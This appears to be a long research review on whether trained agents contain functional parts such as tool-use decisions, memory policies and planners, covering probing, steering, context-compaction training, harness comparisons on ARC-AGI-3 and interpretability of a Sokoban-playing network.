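| Agent | ToolHop, % correct | T-Eval, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 46.2 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.5 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 49.0 | 76 |
| PEARL, built on a 7B model | 56.5 | 77 |

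PEARL outperforms every single-model system in the table, though it leads GPT-4o by only one task on T-Eval. The table doesn't include a single model trained by reinforcement learning, as in Search-R1, on the same questions. We therefore can't tell whether the separate planner helped or whether reinforcement learning and practice with the tools would have done as much for one model. Removing the practice phase lowered the ToolHop score to 33.9%, so a good deal of the advantage does not come from planning.

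Replacing the planning reward with a reward for final success lowered the score further, to 23.4%. Outcome reward worked badly for a planner that has to commit to a whole plan in advance, but this is weak evidence about an agent that can look at each result before choosing its next step. PEARL's planner would have to list the searches about the bridges before discovering the third one.

PEARL has a literal planner, which can also be used with other models. When Wang and colleagues gave its plans to GPT-4o to carry out, GPT-4o's score on ToolHop rose from 49.0% to 55.5%, and Qwen2.5-72B's rose from 45.5% to 51.0%. The planner has its own job and a narrow interface, a plain-text list, because its designers built it that way. Its success is therefore no evidence that a model trained as a whole would develop the same division between planning and execution.

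### Is the decision to use a tool a functional part?

The decision to call a tool is a functional part of a single model only if some pattern in the activations encodes it and researchers can alter that pattern selectively. Researchers have looked for such patterns with probes and steering.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 18 kinds of task that range from trivial to impossible without a tool, such as multiplying small or enormous numbers and recalling real or invented facts. They had each model answer without tools, and labelled a task as needing one if the model failed. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

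They tested four Qwen3 models and two Llama models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The probes reached an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. This is the chance that a probe scores a random task that needs a tool higher than a random task that doesn't, so 0.5 would be guessing. The probes also did well within each level of difficulty (0.83 to 0.91 on the medium tasks), and a probe trained only to separate easy from hard tasks was less useful for controlling tool calls. This suggests that the probes detect more than difficulty, though recognising hard tasks from their wording could explain some of their accuracy. On ordinary question sets, without retraining, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80, so the pattern only partly carries over.

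The models made poor use of this information. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Sun and colleagues therefore used the probe to choose the opening sentence of the reply, either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a sentence announcing that a tool is necessary. The model wrote the rest of the reply and could still depart from that opening. Averaged over the six models, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. The change in accuracy varied widely between models, with Llama-3.1-8B losing about ten points and Llama-3.3-70B gaining about five.

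This passes the decoding test but doesn't show that the model uses the pattern. The probe's output reached the model as a written sentence, which would have worked equally well if the prediction had come from outside the network. The needless calls suggest that the pattern has little influence on what the model does under ordinary prompts. The name is also a problem, because the label records whether the model fails without help. The probe may therefore be detecting something like expected failure, which would be relevant to many decisions besides calling a tool.

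Healy and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether a model's function call differed from a reference answer. The network used the last layer's activations at the function's name, across its arguments and at the closing bracket. It was right for 86% of calls by GPT-OSS-20B, 73% by Llama-3.1-8B and 74% by Qwen-7B. A detector that approved every call would have been right for 76% of GPT-OSS-20B's calls and 83% of Qwen-7B's (1,667 of 2,000). Running the agent several times and checking whether its calls agreed was about 94% or 95% accurate on all three models, but took more computing.

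This evidence also comes from decoding, but it is weaker. The detector works on a call that the model has already written, so it may be picking up an effect of the choice rather than something that helped cause it. Healy and colleagues describe holding back a fifth of the examples for testing, but the counts for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B add up to all 2,411, so the scores may include examples the detector was trained on.

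Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, steered activations instead of only decoding them. They did this for three choices: calling a tool, asking the user for missing information (clarifying), and declining because no available tool fits (abstaining). They collected 8,100 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same request with the same tools, but only one made the target choice. They used several methods to derive steering directions from the differences in activations. They scored the model's first decision, and then whether it also made the right tool call after a follow-up message supplied the missing information or tool.

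| Model | Score | Unsteered | Instructed in the prompt | Best steering method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | First decision | 32.00% | 40.50% | 42.00% |
| | With follow-up | 13.00% | 24.50% | 18.25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First decision | 25.67% | 41.00% | 29.17% |
| | With follow-up | 2.00% | 20.75% | 4.00% |
| Gemma-2-9B | First decision | 38.67% | 65.67% | 46.33% |
| | With follow-up | 20.50% | 45.25% | 26.50% |

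The last column slightly overstates how well steering works, because it takes the best of several methods for each score. Even so, an instruction in the prompt did better in five of the six rows. Steering beat the instruction in 600 longer conversations, but completion rates were very low with both. The best steering methods completed 63 conversations with Qwen3-8B, 42 with Llama and 7 with Gemma, compared with 57, 28 and 6 with the instruction.

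These results show that steering the network internally can shift the decision somewhat. The network may not normally use the same direction to make its own decisions, because strong enough steering can change behaviour by routes that the model doesn't usually take. Cai and colleagues also report scores for mathematics and safety, but they steered those tasks with other directions, so we can't tell what the tool directions do to unrelated abilities. The weak follow-up scores suggest, if anything, that the tool directions affect the first response more than whatever keeps track of the task.

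None of these three teams used reinforcement learning to train its models to use tools. They used general-purpose models as released, though the developers may have already trained some of them this way (Ye and colleagues mention that Qwen3-8B already incorporates reinforcement learning). The results are therefore only indirect evidence about end-to-end trained agents. Rewarding a model for completing whole tasks might strengthen a weak link between needing a tool and calling one, or it might produce the same behaviour in some other way.

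*StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) provides behavioural evidence on what reinforcement does to the decision. It compared Qwen3-8B's responses to pairs of situations that differed in one condition. When the model had all the information it needed, it chose the right function at least 97% of the time. When a required value was missing, the model recognised this in its reasoning in 95% of responses, but asked the user for the value in only 65%. In one case, it ended its reasoning by deciding to ask for a phone number, then made the call with an invented one.

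Lu and colleagues built about 30,000 training situations of this sort. If a value is missing, the model earns a reward for asking first and then making the right call, and nothing for calling too soon. They added a second signal for each token y_t. A frozen copy of the starting model scores the token in the actual situation and in its paired situation, with a description of suitable behaviour for each, and the signal is

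r_t = log π₀(y_t | actual situation) − log π₀(y_t | paired situation)

limited to the range from −1 to 1. A token that assumes the phone number is known fits the paired situation better, so it gets a negative score even if the attempt as a whole succeeds.

With the outcome reward alone, the 8B model's accuracy on multi-turn tasks rose from 45.5% to 53.0%, but the rate at which it invented tool use when it had no tool also rose, from 59.8% to 62.2%. For a 4B model, accuracy rose from 39.8% to 46.9% and invented tool use from 49.9% to 54.7%. Adding the second signal brought the 8B model to 55.2% accuracy and 56.1% invented tool use. So carrying out calls well and judging whether to make one are different functional roles, and training can improve one while the other gets worse. These scores don't show whether different parts of the network carry out the two roles.

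Jin and colleagues released their trained models, which makes a more direct experiment possible. When a Search-R1 model finishes a stretch of reasoning, its next marker opens either a query or an answer. Researchers could record the activations at that point on a question where the model searched, then patch them into a run on a question where it would have answered. If the model then wrote a sensible query about the new question, and its grammar and arithmetic stayed intact, they would have a good case for calling the activation pattern a functional part. Repeating the experiment on the original Qwen2.5 model would show whether the part already existed before training with the reward.

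## Is memory still a component when the model manages its own context?

When the bridge agent's context window fills up, some text has to go. In a pipeline agent, an engineer's code determines what to keep. Developers now also train models to make that choice, which separates two things that the word "memory" used to cover. The memory store is whatever holds information between steps, such as a database, a file or the text in the context window. The memory policy is the rule for what to write, keep, shorten and delete. A pipeline agent has both in its harness. Training can move much of the policy into the model's weights, but in the agents described here the store stays outside the network.

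### Reading 100,000 tokens with a 1,000-token memory

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, to read documents much longer than their context window, which was limited to about 8,000 tokens. A program cuts the document into chunks of 5,000 tokens. On each pass, the model receives the question, its current memory and the next chunk, and writes a new memory that replaces the old one. After the last chunk, the model writes its answer from only the question and the memory.

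Suppose the document has 100,000 tokens, the model reads it in chunks of 5,000, and the memory holds 1,000 (the real limit was 1,024). The model needs 20 passes to read the document and one more to answer. On each reading pass after the first, it takes in 6,000 tokens of old memory and new text and writes a new memory at most one sixth as long. The final memory has at most 1,000 tokens for the whole document, an average of 50 tokens, or a couple of sentences, per chunk.

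Giving each chunk an equal share of the space would waste most of it, since most chunks have nothing to do with the question. But the model can't always tell what it will need later. If the third chunk names the designers of both railway bridges and the fifteenth gives the dates, the model has to keep both names for twelve passes before it learns which one it needs, since the program never shows it the third chunk again.

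The model also has to copy facts correctly at each rewrite. A date from the first chunk goes through 19 rewrites before the answer. If each rewrite had a 99% chance of preserving the date, the chance that it stayed correct through all 19 would be 0.99^19, or about 83%. At 95% per rewrite, the chance would be about 38%.

During the seventh pass, the memory is ordinary tokens in the prompt, next to the question and the seventh chunk. Between passes, the program that calls the model stores it as text. The network computes activations from this text, but only the text carries over to the next pass, and the weights don't change. An engineer could print the memory, correct a date in it, or give it to a different model.

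The store therefore meets the standard for a separate module rather easily. It has its own storage and a narrow interface of 1,000 tokens. The final pass has no other access to the document, so an engineer who swapped the two designers' names just before it would leave the model with no way to check the original. (The model might still know the right answer from its earlier training.)

### How reward teaches a model what to keep

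MemAgent's training scores only the final answer, not the memories the model writes along the way. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training compares that reward with the average for the same question, much as Group Relative Policy Optimization does. Every token the model wrote in all 21 passes gets the same credit, whether it recorded the decisive date or a useless detail. Training can still work because, over many questions, memories that contain the right facts lead to right answers more often.

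*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of signal for an agent that searches. At every turn, the model writes a passage called the internal state, which combines what it has found with its reasoning about what to do next. It then writes a query. After the model has used the results to write a new internal state and a new action, the program deletes the previous turn's state, query and results. The reward depends on correct answers, with no bonus for using less memory. If the model doesn't carry a fact forward, it loses that fact and usually fails to earn the reward.

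The program in MEM1 still keeps track of one thing for the model, which is how many turns remain. It adds this number to each search result because a model without its history has trouble judging when to stop.

In MemAgent and MEM1, code sets the time for each rewrite. Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory as Action*, gave that choice to the model too. Their agent, MemAct, numbers each record in its context, where a record is one action and its result. Besides searching, the model can call an editing function with a set I of record numbers and a note c. The context then changes from H to

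H′ = {z in H whose number is not in I} ⊕ (I, c)

where ⊕ means adding to the end. The bridge agent might list records 2 and 4, two long pages about the newer bridge, and write a note that the north bridge is older. The harness removes both pages and adds the call, with its note, as a new record, which the model can delete later. Completing the task earns 1. Breaking a limit, such as 20,000 tokens of context or 40 steps, costs 0.1, and every other outcome earns 0.

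Editing the context complicates training. The training program must compute each token's probability from the context the model had when it wrote that token, which may include text that was later deleted. Zhang and colleagues split each attempt at every edit and train on each piece with its own context. They argue that masking the deleted text would not be enough, because the activations at later tokens already contain information from it. This objection applies to MEM1, which uses a mask in training. For the same reason, deleting text from the window leaves some of the memory in the activations, unless the harness discards those computed from the deleted text and runs the model again on what remains.

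### How much the trained policy helps

Yu and colleagues tested MemAgent on questions whose answers they had buried in distracting text. At 7,000 tokens, the trained 7B model answered 81.25% correctly, compared with 52.34% for the original Qwen2.5-7B reading the whole text at once. At 896,000 tokens, the scores were 74.22% and 1.56%. The trained model still reached 71.88% at 3.5 million tokens, which takes about 700 rewrites of its memory. If lost facts caused the whole decline, the model would have lost a needed fact in well under one rewrite in a thousand.

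Some of that advantage comes from reading in chunks. The same procedure without reinforcement learning also beat the original models on these questions, but its scores fell substantially as the documents grew. On a set of shorter, denser texts, it gave little improvement or made the results worse. So the store was of limited use until training taught the model to use it well.

MEM1 has a similar baseline, an untrained 7B model with the same prompt and deletions. Zhou and colleagues combined several questions into one task and counted the answers that were exactly correct.

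| Agent | Correct out of 2 | Correct out of 16 | Peak tokens, 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, full history | 0.268 | 0.165 | 4,330 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEM1's deletions | 0.262 | 0.396 | 1,330 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, full history | 0.732 | 0.567 | 3,840 |
| MEM1 (7B) | 0.709 | 1.97 | 1,040 |

MEM1 did far better than the untrained model with the same deletions, but this comparison doesn't isolate memory because reward training also improves searching and answering. MEM1 also beat the 14B model when given 16 questions, but it got only about two right (12%), almost the same number as when it had eight questions (1.87). A shortage of memory could explain this, but so could the limit of 20 turns, which leaves little more than one search for each of the 16 questions.

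MemAct offers a cleaner comparison because Zhang and colleagues also used the same data to train a version without the editing function. They call this version Search-R1, after the method it follows. The scores below are for 14B models on tasks of two to eight questions.

| Agent | Who picks the moment to edit | 2 questions | 8 questions | Average | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | No editing | 62.5% | 39.3% | 51.4% | 193,000 |
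| MemAct, supervised training only | The model | 65.2% | 49.3% | 55.3% | 94,000 |
| MemAct, with reinforcement learning | The model | 66.0% | 54.3% | 59.1% | 82,000 |
| MemAct, fixed schedule | Code, every five turns | 67.2% | 51.6% | 58.2% | 70,000 |

Editing helped a lot on long tasks and only slightly on short ones, as one would expect if its main benefit is clearing away clutter. (The text of *Memory as Action* also gives 48.5% for the supervised version, but the average of the scores at each length is 55.3%.)

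The last two rows compare a model that chooses when to edit its context with one that edits on a fixed schedule. Choosing the timing gave an average gain of 0.9 points, but the model scored lower than the fixed schedule at two questions and 2.7 points higher at eight. With 200 tasks at each length, this is weak evidence that the model learned when to edit. The model on the fixed schedule still chose what to delete and what to write, and those choices may account for most of the benefit.

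Engineers also influenced when MemAct edits its context. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both 2025 models, often ignored the editing function, called it repeatedly, or lost track of the task after an edit. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave DeepSeek-V3.1 reminders to edit while it produced worked examples, with gentle reminders once the context passed 8,000 tokens and strict ones after 16,000. They then removed the reminders and trained MemAct to imitate the successful examples, so its policy began as a copy of behaviour prompted by hard-coded thresholds.

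Reinforcement learning did change that policy, and differently for each model. On tasks with eight questions, the 7B model went from 2.8 edits per task to 3.7, usually deleting about six records at a time. The 14B model's edits fell into two groups, deleting either about two records or about six. Zhang and colleagues interpret the small deletions as tidying during research and the large ones as clearing up after finishing a question. Their interpretation describes behaviour and doesn't establish whether the network represents the two kinds of edit differently.

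### Can another model write the memory?

Work from 2026 concentrates on the summaries that models write for compaction. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) effectively ran the replacement test for a separate module. They kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent that repaired software and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the agent solved 50.5% with its own summaries, 49.0% with those of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 55.5% with those of Qwen3.5-27B.

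The agent wrote or received only about one summary per task, yet the choice of writer moved the result by 6.5 points, or about 13 tasks. Summary writing can thus be a separate module, because its output is text that another model can read. Li and colleagues nevertheless trained one set of weights to do both jobs, giving the summary and the programming the same reward for a completed task. They compared this with a version in which the summary tokens didn't count towards training:

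| Model | Test | Summaries not trained | Summaries trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 12.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | SWE-bench Verified | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.7% | 26.2% |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks. Training the summaries helped in all four cases, although the gains on SWE-bench Verified were about as large as the variation between runs. The summaries became longer and more detailed with this training and shorter without it.

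A reward for the whole task is a blunt way to judge a summary when dozens of actions follow it. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, added a signal based on what a summary is for. They compare the model's next-token probabilities with the summary in its context, π(·|h̃), and with the full history, π(·|h). For a single token, the difference is

D = KL(π(·|h̃) ‖ π(·|h)) = Σ_a π(a|h̃) · log [π(a|h̃) / π(a|h)]

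and a summary's score is minus the total of D over the actions that follow it, up to the next compaction. Suppose the bridge agent, with its full history, would search the newspaper archive with probability 0.8 and the local history society with probability 0.2. A summary that omits an important clue makes these 0.5 and 0.5, so D = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. A better summary that gives 0.75 and 0.25 has a D of about 0.007. The signal doesn't require any particular facts in the summary, only that the model behave as it would have with the original text.

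The same comparison also trains the actions after the summary, pushing their probabilities towards what they would be given the full history. Jiang and colleagues tested each signal separately with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on SWE-bench Verified and BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 58.2% | 46.8% |
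| Plus signal for the summary | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| Plus signal for later actions | 60.3% | 47.1% |
| Plus both signals | 62.8% | 51.1% |
| Task reward, four times the window, no compaction | 63.8% | 55.5% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the gains from each signal alone add up to 1.4 points, while the two together gained 4.3. Results varied by one to four points between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, the pattern suggests that writing a summary and working from one are skills that have to fit each other, which makes the learned policy less like a module that an engineer could improve on its own. Li and colleagues ran their replacement experiment on models before this joint training, so it doesn't settle whether a jointly trained agent would work as well with summaries it didn't write.

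Companies also train released models for compaction. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the programming model as the company's first "natively trained" to work across several context windows by compaction. Li and colleagues report that the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, includes CompactionRL.

These agents divide up the memory policy in different ways:

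| Agent | Picks when to edit | Picks what to delete | Writes the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | Code, after each chunk | Code | Model |
| MEM1 | Code, every turn | Code | Model |
| MemAct | Model | Model | Model |
| CompactionRL and RECAP | Code, near the limit | Code, which spares the latest steps | Model |

In all of these systems, the harness carries out the edit and stores the text. The description "the model manages its own memory" is therefore closest to true for MemAct, and for the others it mostly means that the model writes the notes.

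### The same model with two kinds of memory

Another way to find out what a memory component does is to keep the model the same and change the harness. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize, allows this. Its tasks are simple turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people.

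In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's newest model with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the visible notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compact long conversations.

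| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is smallest at maximum effort and largest at low effort. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every setting, roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. It also warns against comparing the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model,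 GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the Standard harness.

An experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol gives a likely reason for the gap. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the context passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, and spent a long time working out the game again before each move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a favourable harness, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support the same explanation. The Standard harness of September may not have worked exactly like the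 official one of July, so applying the explanation to Astra is only a reasonable guess.

ARC Prize used the same Astra weights in both set-ups, so the difference in results must come from what surrounded the weights. Much of what we'd call the agent's memory is therefore outside the network, where an engineer can replace it and measure the effect. This is strong evidence that this external store is a real component of the agent.

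The Provider Adapter result is weaker evidence that the component is only a memory. The adapter changed both the retained reasoning and the handling of long conversations, and ARC Prize didn't report their effects separately. Reasoning also contains plans as well as facts. Even Astra's visible notes mixed the two, in a shorthand it made up for each game. One note recorded the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing, while another listed three moves to make in order. A harness that discards such text removes part of the planner along with the memory.

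The gap also depends on the model's training. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and with summaries of long conversations, so the Provider Adapter gave Astra conditions close to those of its training. A model trained to rely on short visible notes might lose much less with the Standard harness. The 36-point gap at maximum effort therefore measures how well a learned policy fits a particular store, and isn't a general estimate of how much memory helps.

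None of this shows how the network handles what it reads. A particular group of attention heads might find the relevant note and pass it on, or that work might be spread over most of the layers, which also do other work. Either network would do badly if the harness discarded its reasoning. ARC Prize compared scores, costs and actions, which can't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the activations while keeping the harness and the text the same.

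## Can training by reward alone produce a planner?

Researchers have run experiments of this kind most thoroughly on small networks that play games. The best-studied case is a network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban from reward. It had no worked solutions to copy and no search program to help it pick moves, so any planner it contains came from training. The network writes no text, so any planning it does is latent.

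### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push a box but not pull it, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Here is a small invented board, with solid walls all around it:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | player | | | |
| **2** | | box | | wall |
| **3** | | | wall | wall |
| **4** | | | | target |

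Pushing the box right, from b2 to c2, brings it closer to the target but loses the game. At c2 the box has walls to its right and below it, so the player can't stand on either square to push it back out. The solution is to push the box down twice, walk round to a4, and push it right twice. Researchers use levels with four boxes in an eight-by-eight area, so the effect of a bad push may appear only much later.

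In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent has no explicit model for predicting what its actions will do. MuZero, by contrast, runs a tree search on a learned model of its environment before each move. The Sokoban agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, lost 1 for taking a box off a target, and paid a small penalty for every step. These rewards give more guidance than an outcome reward, but they contain no information about how to plan.

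The network is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). The version that later researchers examined has three layers, each with 32 channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. A layer updates each channel using kernels, small blocks of weights that combine the values on a square with those on its neighbours. The same kernels apply everywhere on the board.

Before each move, the network runs its three layers in order and then repeats the whole stack twice more. Each run through the stack is a tick. If s_t is the content of all the layers after step t, i_t is the encoded picture of the board, and f is one tick, then

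s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

Because s_{t−1} appears on the right-hand side, the network carries information from one move to the next in its activations, whereas the language-model agents in the previous section had to carry it in text. Information about where things are travels slowly, since a kernel passes it only about one square each time a layer runs.

### Why good play doesn't prove planning

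After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A network whose structure mirrored a classical planning algorithm solved 56%, and one that combined model-free learning with imagined rollouts solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planning agent to cope with new layouts, learn from fairly little data, and improve when given more time to compute. To test the last of these, they made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The agents then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The researchers resisted definitions that require explicit look-ahead, because a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly might not meet such a definition even if it acted with just as much foresight.

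This is a reasonable way to show that the agent fills the functional role of planning, but it leaves open whether anything inside the network represents a plan. Extra time could also help because information about a distant wall takes several ticks to reach the squares near a box. A rule of thumb based on nearby walls and targets would then work better after a pause, even if the network never represented a future push.

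### Three conditions for planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside the network instead. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

- It forms plans.
- It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
- Its plans influence what it does.

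The definition doesn't require an explicit world model, as long as the agent predicts consequences in some way.

They trained their own DRC and guessed that it might plan square by square, using two concepts. "Agent approach direction" is the side from which the agent will next step onto a square. "Box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. On the board above, a correct plan has the box push direction "down" at b2 and b3, "right" at b4 and c4, and "never" everywhere else. Because these labels describe future moves, the researchers could fill them in only after the agent had finished an episode.

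They then trained linear probes to predict the labels. The smallest, a 1x1 probe, uses only one layer's 32 activations for one square, and has 160 weights (32 for each of the five labels). They also trained baseline probes on the raw picture of the board, and the probes on the network's activations did far better at every layer. Letting a probe also use the eight surrounding squares hardly improved it, so the network seems to store its plan for a square in that square's activations.

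This is good evidence that the activations predict the future, but the baseline is weak. A linear probe that gets only a square or two of the picture as input can't determine how the walls and targets are arranged. The other probes may beat it by relying on something simpler that correlates with the agent's later route.

Reading the probes after every tick shows routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, until they join. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search. When the agent stood still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans became steadily better predictions of what it would do. Routes also formed in levels from which the researchers had removed the player.

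The evidence for evaluation is less direct. In some levels, the early plan takes a box through a corridor where the agent could never get behind it, and a few ticks later the plan switches to a longer route that works. In others, the plan first sends two boxes to the same target, then sends one of them to a different target. Bush and colleagues selected these examples to illustrate the pattern, so the examples don't show how common it is. When the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in some levels but stayed the same in others.

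A more systematic test used levels where the obvious first push seals off a corridor that has another box at its far end. An agent that plans ahead should avoid that push and need more time when the corridor is longer. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no pause for corridors of 2 squares, a two-step pause for 10 squares, and a three-step pause for 14. During the pause, the probes show a route extending back from the far end of the corridor, and the agent's first push changes once the route reaches the entrance. This is closer to what a search would do than to slow-moving information, although either could explain why longer corridors require longer pauses.

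### Changing the plan

The strongest results come from interventions. A probe has a vector w_k for each label k, and adding it to a square's activations g should make the network represent that label there:

g′ = g + w_k

Bush and colleagues built 400 levels that gave the agent a choice between a short and a long route. In 200 it walked the route, and in the other 200 it pushed a box along it. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

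| What the researchers changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, vectors from probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, vectors from probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of about the same size sometimes worked, and their success rates varied a lot, so part of the effect in layer 1 may just come from disrupting the network. The rest is hard to explain unless the network uses these representations to act. The researchers supplied only the first direction on the long route, and the network found the remaining steps itself.

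### How the network builds and prunes a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another DRC of the same design and managed to explain much of its planning from the weights. They found that they didn't need probes to read the plan, because single channels already contain it. A high value on a square in a "box down" channel means that a box on that square will go down. They call these path channels, and sorted all 96 channels in the three layers by hand:

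| Group | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Path channels: where boxes will go | 20 |
| Path channels: where the agent will go | 10 |
| Path channels: several directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

To test this sorting, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute the values from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. There are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

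Editing the channels also changed the agent's actions more reliably than editing with probes. Edits to the box channels redirected the next action in 86.3% of cases, and edits to the agent channels did so in 53.2%. With earlier probes, the rates were 82.5% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The probes had therefore roughly located the plan without isolating the channels that drive the agent's actions.

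Some path channels represent moves within about ten steps, and others represent later moves. Suppose two boxes will cross the same square, the first going right and the second going down. The long-term "down" channel stores the second push until the first has happened, and the value then moves to a short-term channel. Someone dividing this network into modules would probably call this memory, although it stores the plan itself.

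The plan comes together in four ways:

1. Starting. Weights that read the board put positive values around the boxes and targets.
2. Extending. Some kernels copy a positive value to the next square along, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Others carry a route round a corner, but they are weaker, so the network turns mainly when it can't continue straight.
3. Pruning. Obstacles produce negative values. The kernels that extend a route carry these back along it and erase it.
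4. Choosing. When two directions compete for a square, their short-term channels inhibit each other until only the stronger remains.

To illustrate this on the invented board with simple arithmetic, suppose that every route starts with a value of 1 and grows one square per pass, and that two routes stop growing when they join. Suppose also that a wall in the way of a route gets −2, which then moves back one square per pass and adds to whatever value is there. Only the "right" and "down" channels matter here.

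| Pass | "Right" at b2, c2, d2 | "Down" at b2, b3 | "Right" at b4, c4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, −1, −2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | −1, −1, −2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

At the start, the box puts a 1 in both channels at b2, and the target puts a 1 at c4, because a push to the right from there would reach it. After one pass, the route down from the box reaches b4, where it meets the route traced back from the target. But the box's square still has a 1 for each direction. On the second pass, the route to the right runs into the wall at d2, producing a negative value that reaches c2 on the third pass and b2 on the fourth. At b2, "down" is now 1 and "right" is −1. The remaining positive values give the solution: down, down, right, right. Other channels compute the walk to each pushing position.

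The real network is messier, with several channels for each direction, and it can select a completed route before a dead end has faded. Still, Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning step directly. In a level where a route had run into a wall, they made the negative value there positive, and the plan continued straight through the wall. They repeated this on moments from 512 levels when part of a plan was about to fade. The change kept the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. In the table above, this would be like replacing −2 with 2, which would leave the fatal push to the right as a possible move.

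They traced only one network in detail, but found similar path channels and kernels in four others that started from different random weights. Some behaviour remains unexplained, including what makes the agent leave one box and work on another.

### What "planner" names in this network

Together, these studies satisfy the three conditions fairly well. The pruning experiments matter most for evaluation, where the evidence from probes was thin.

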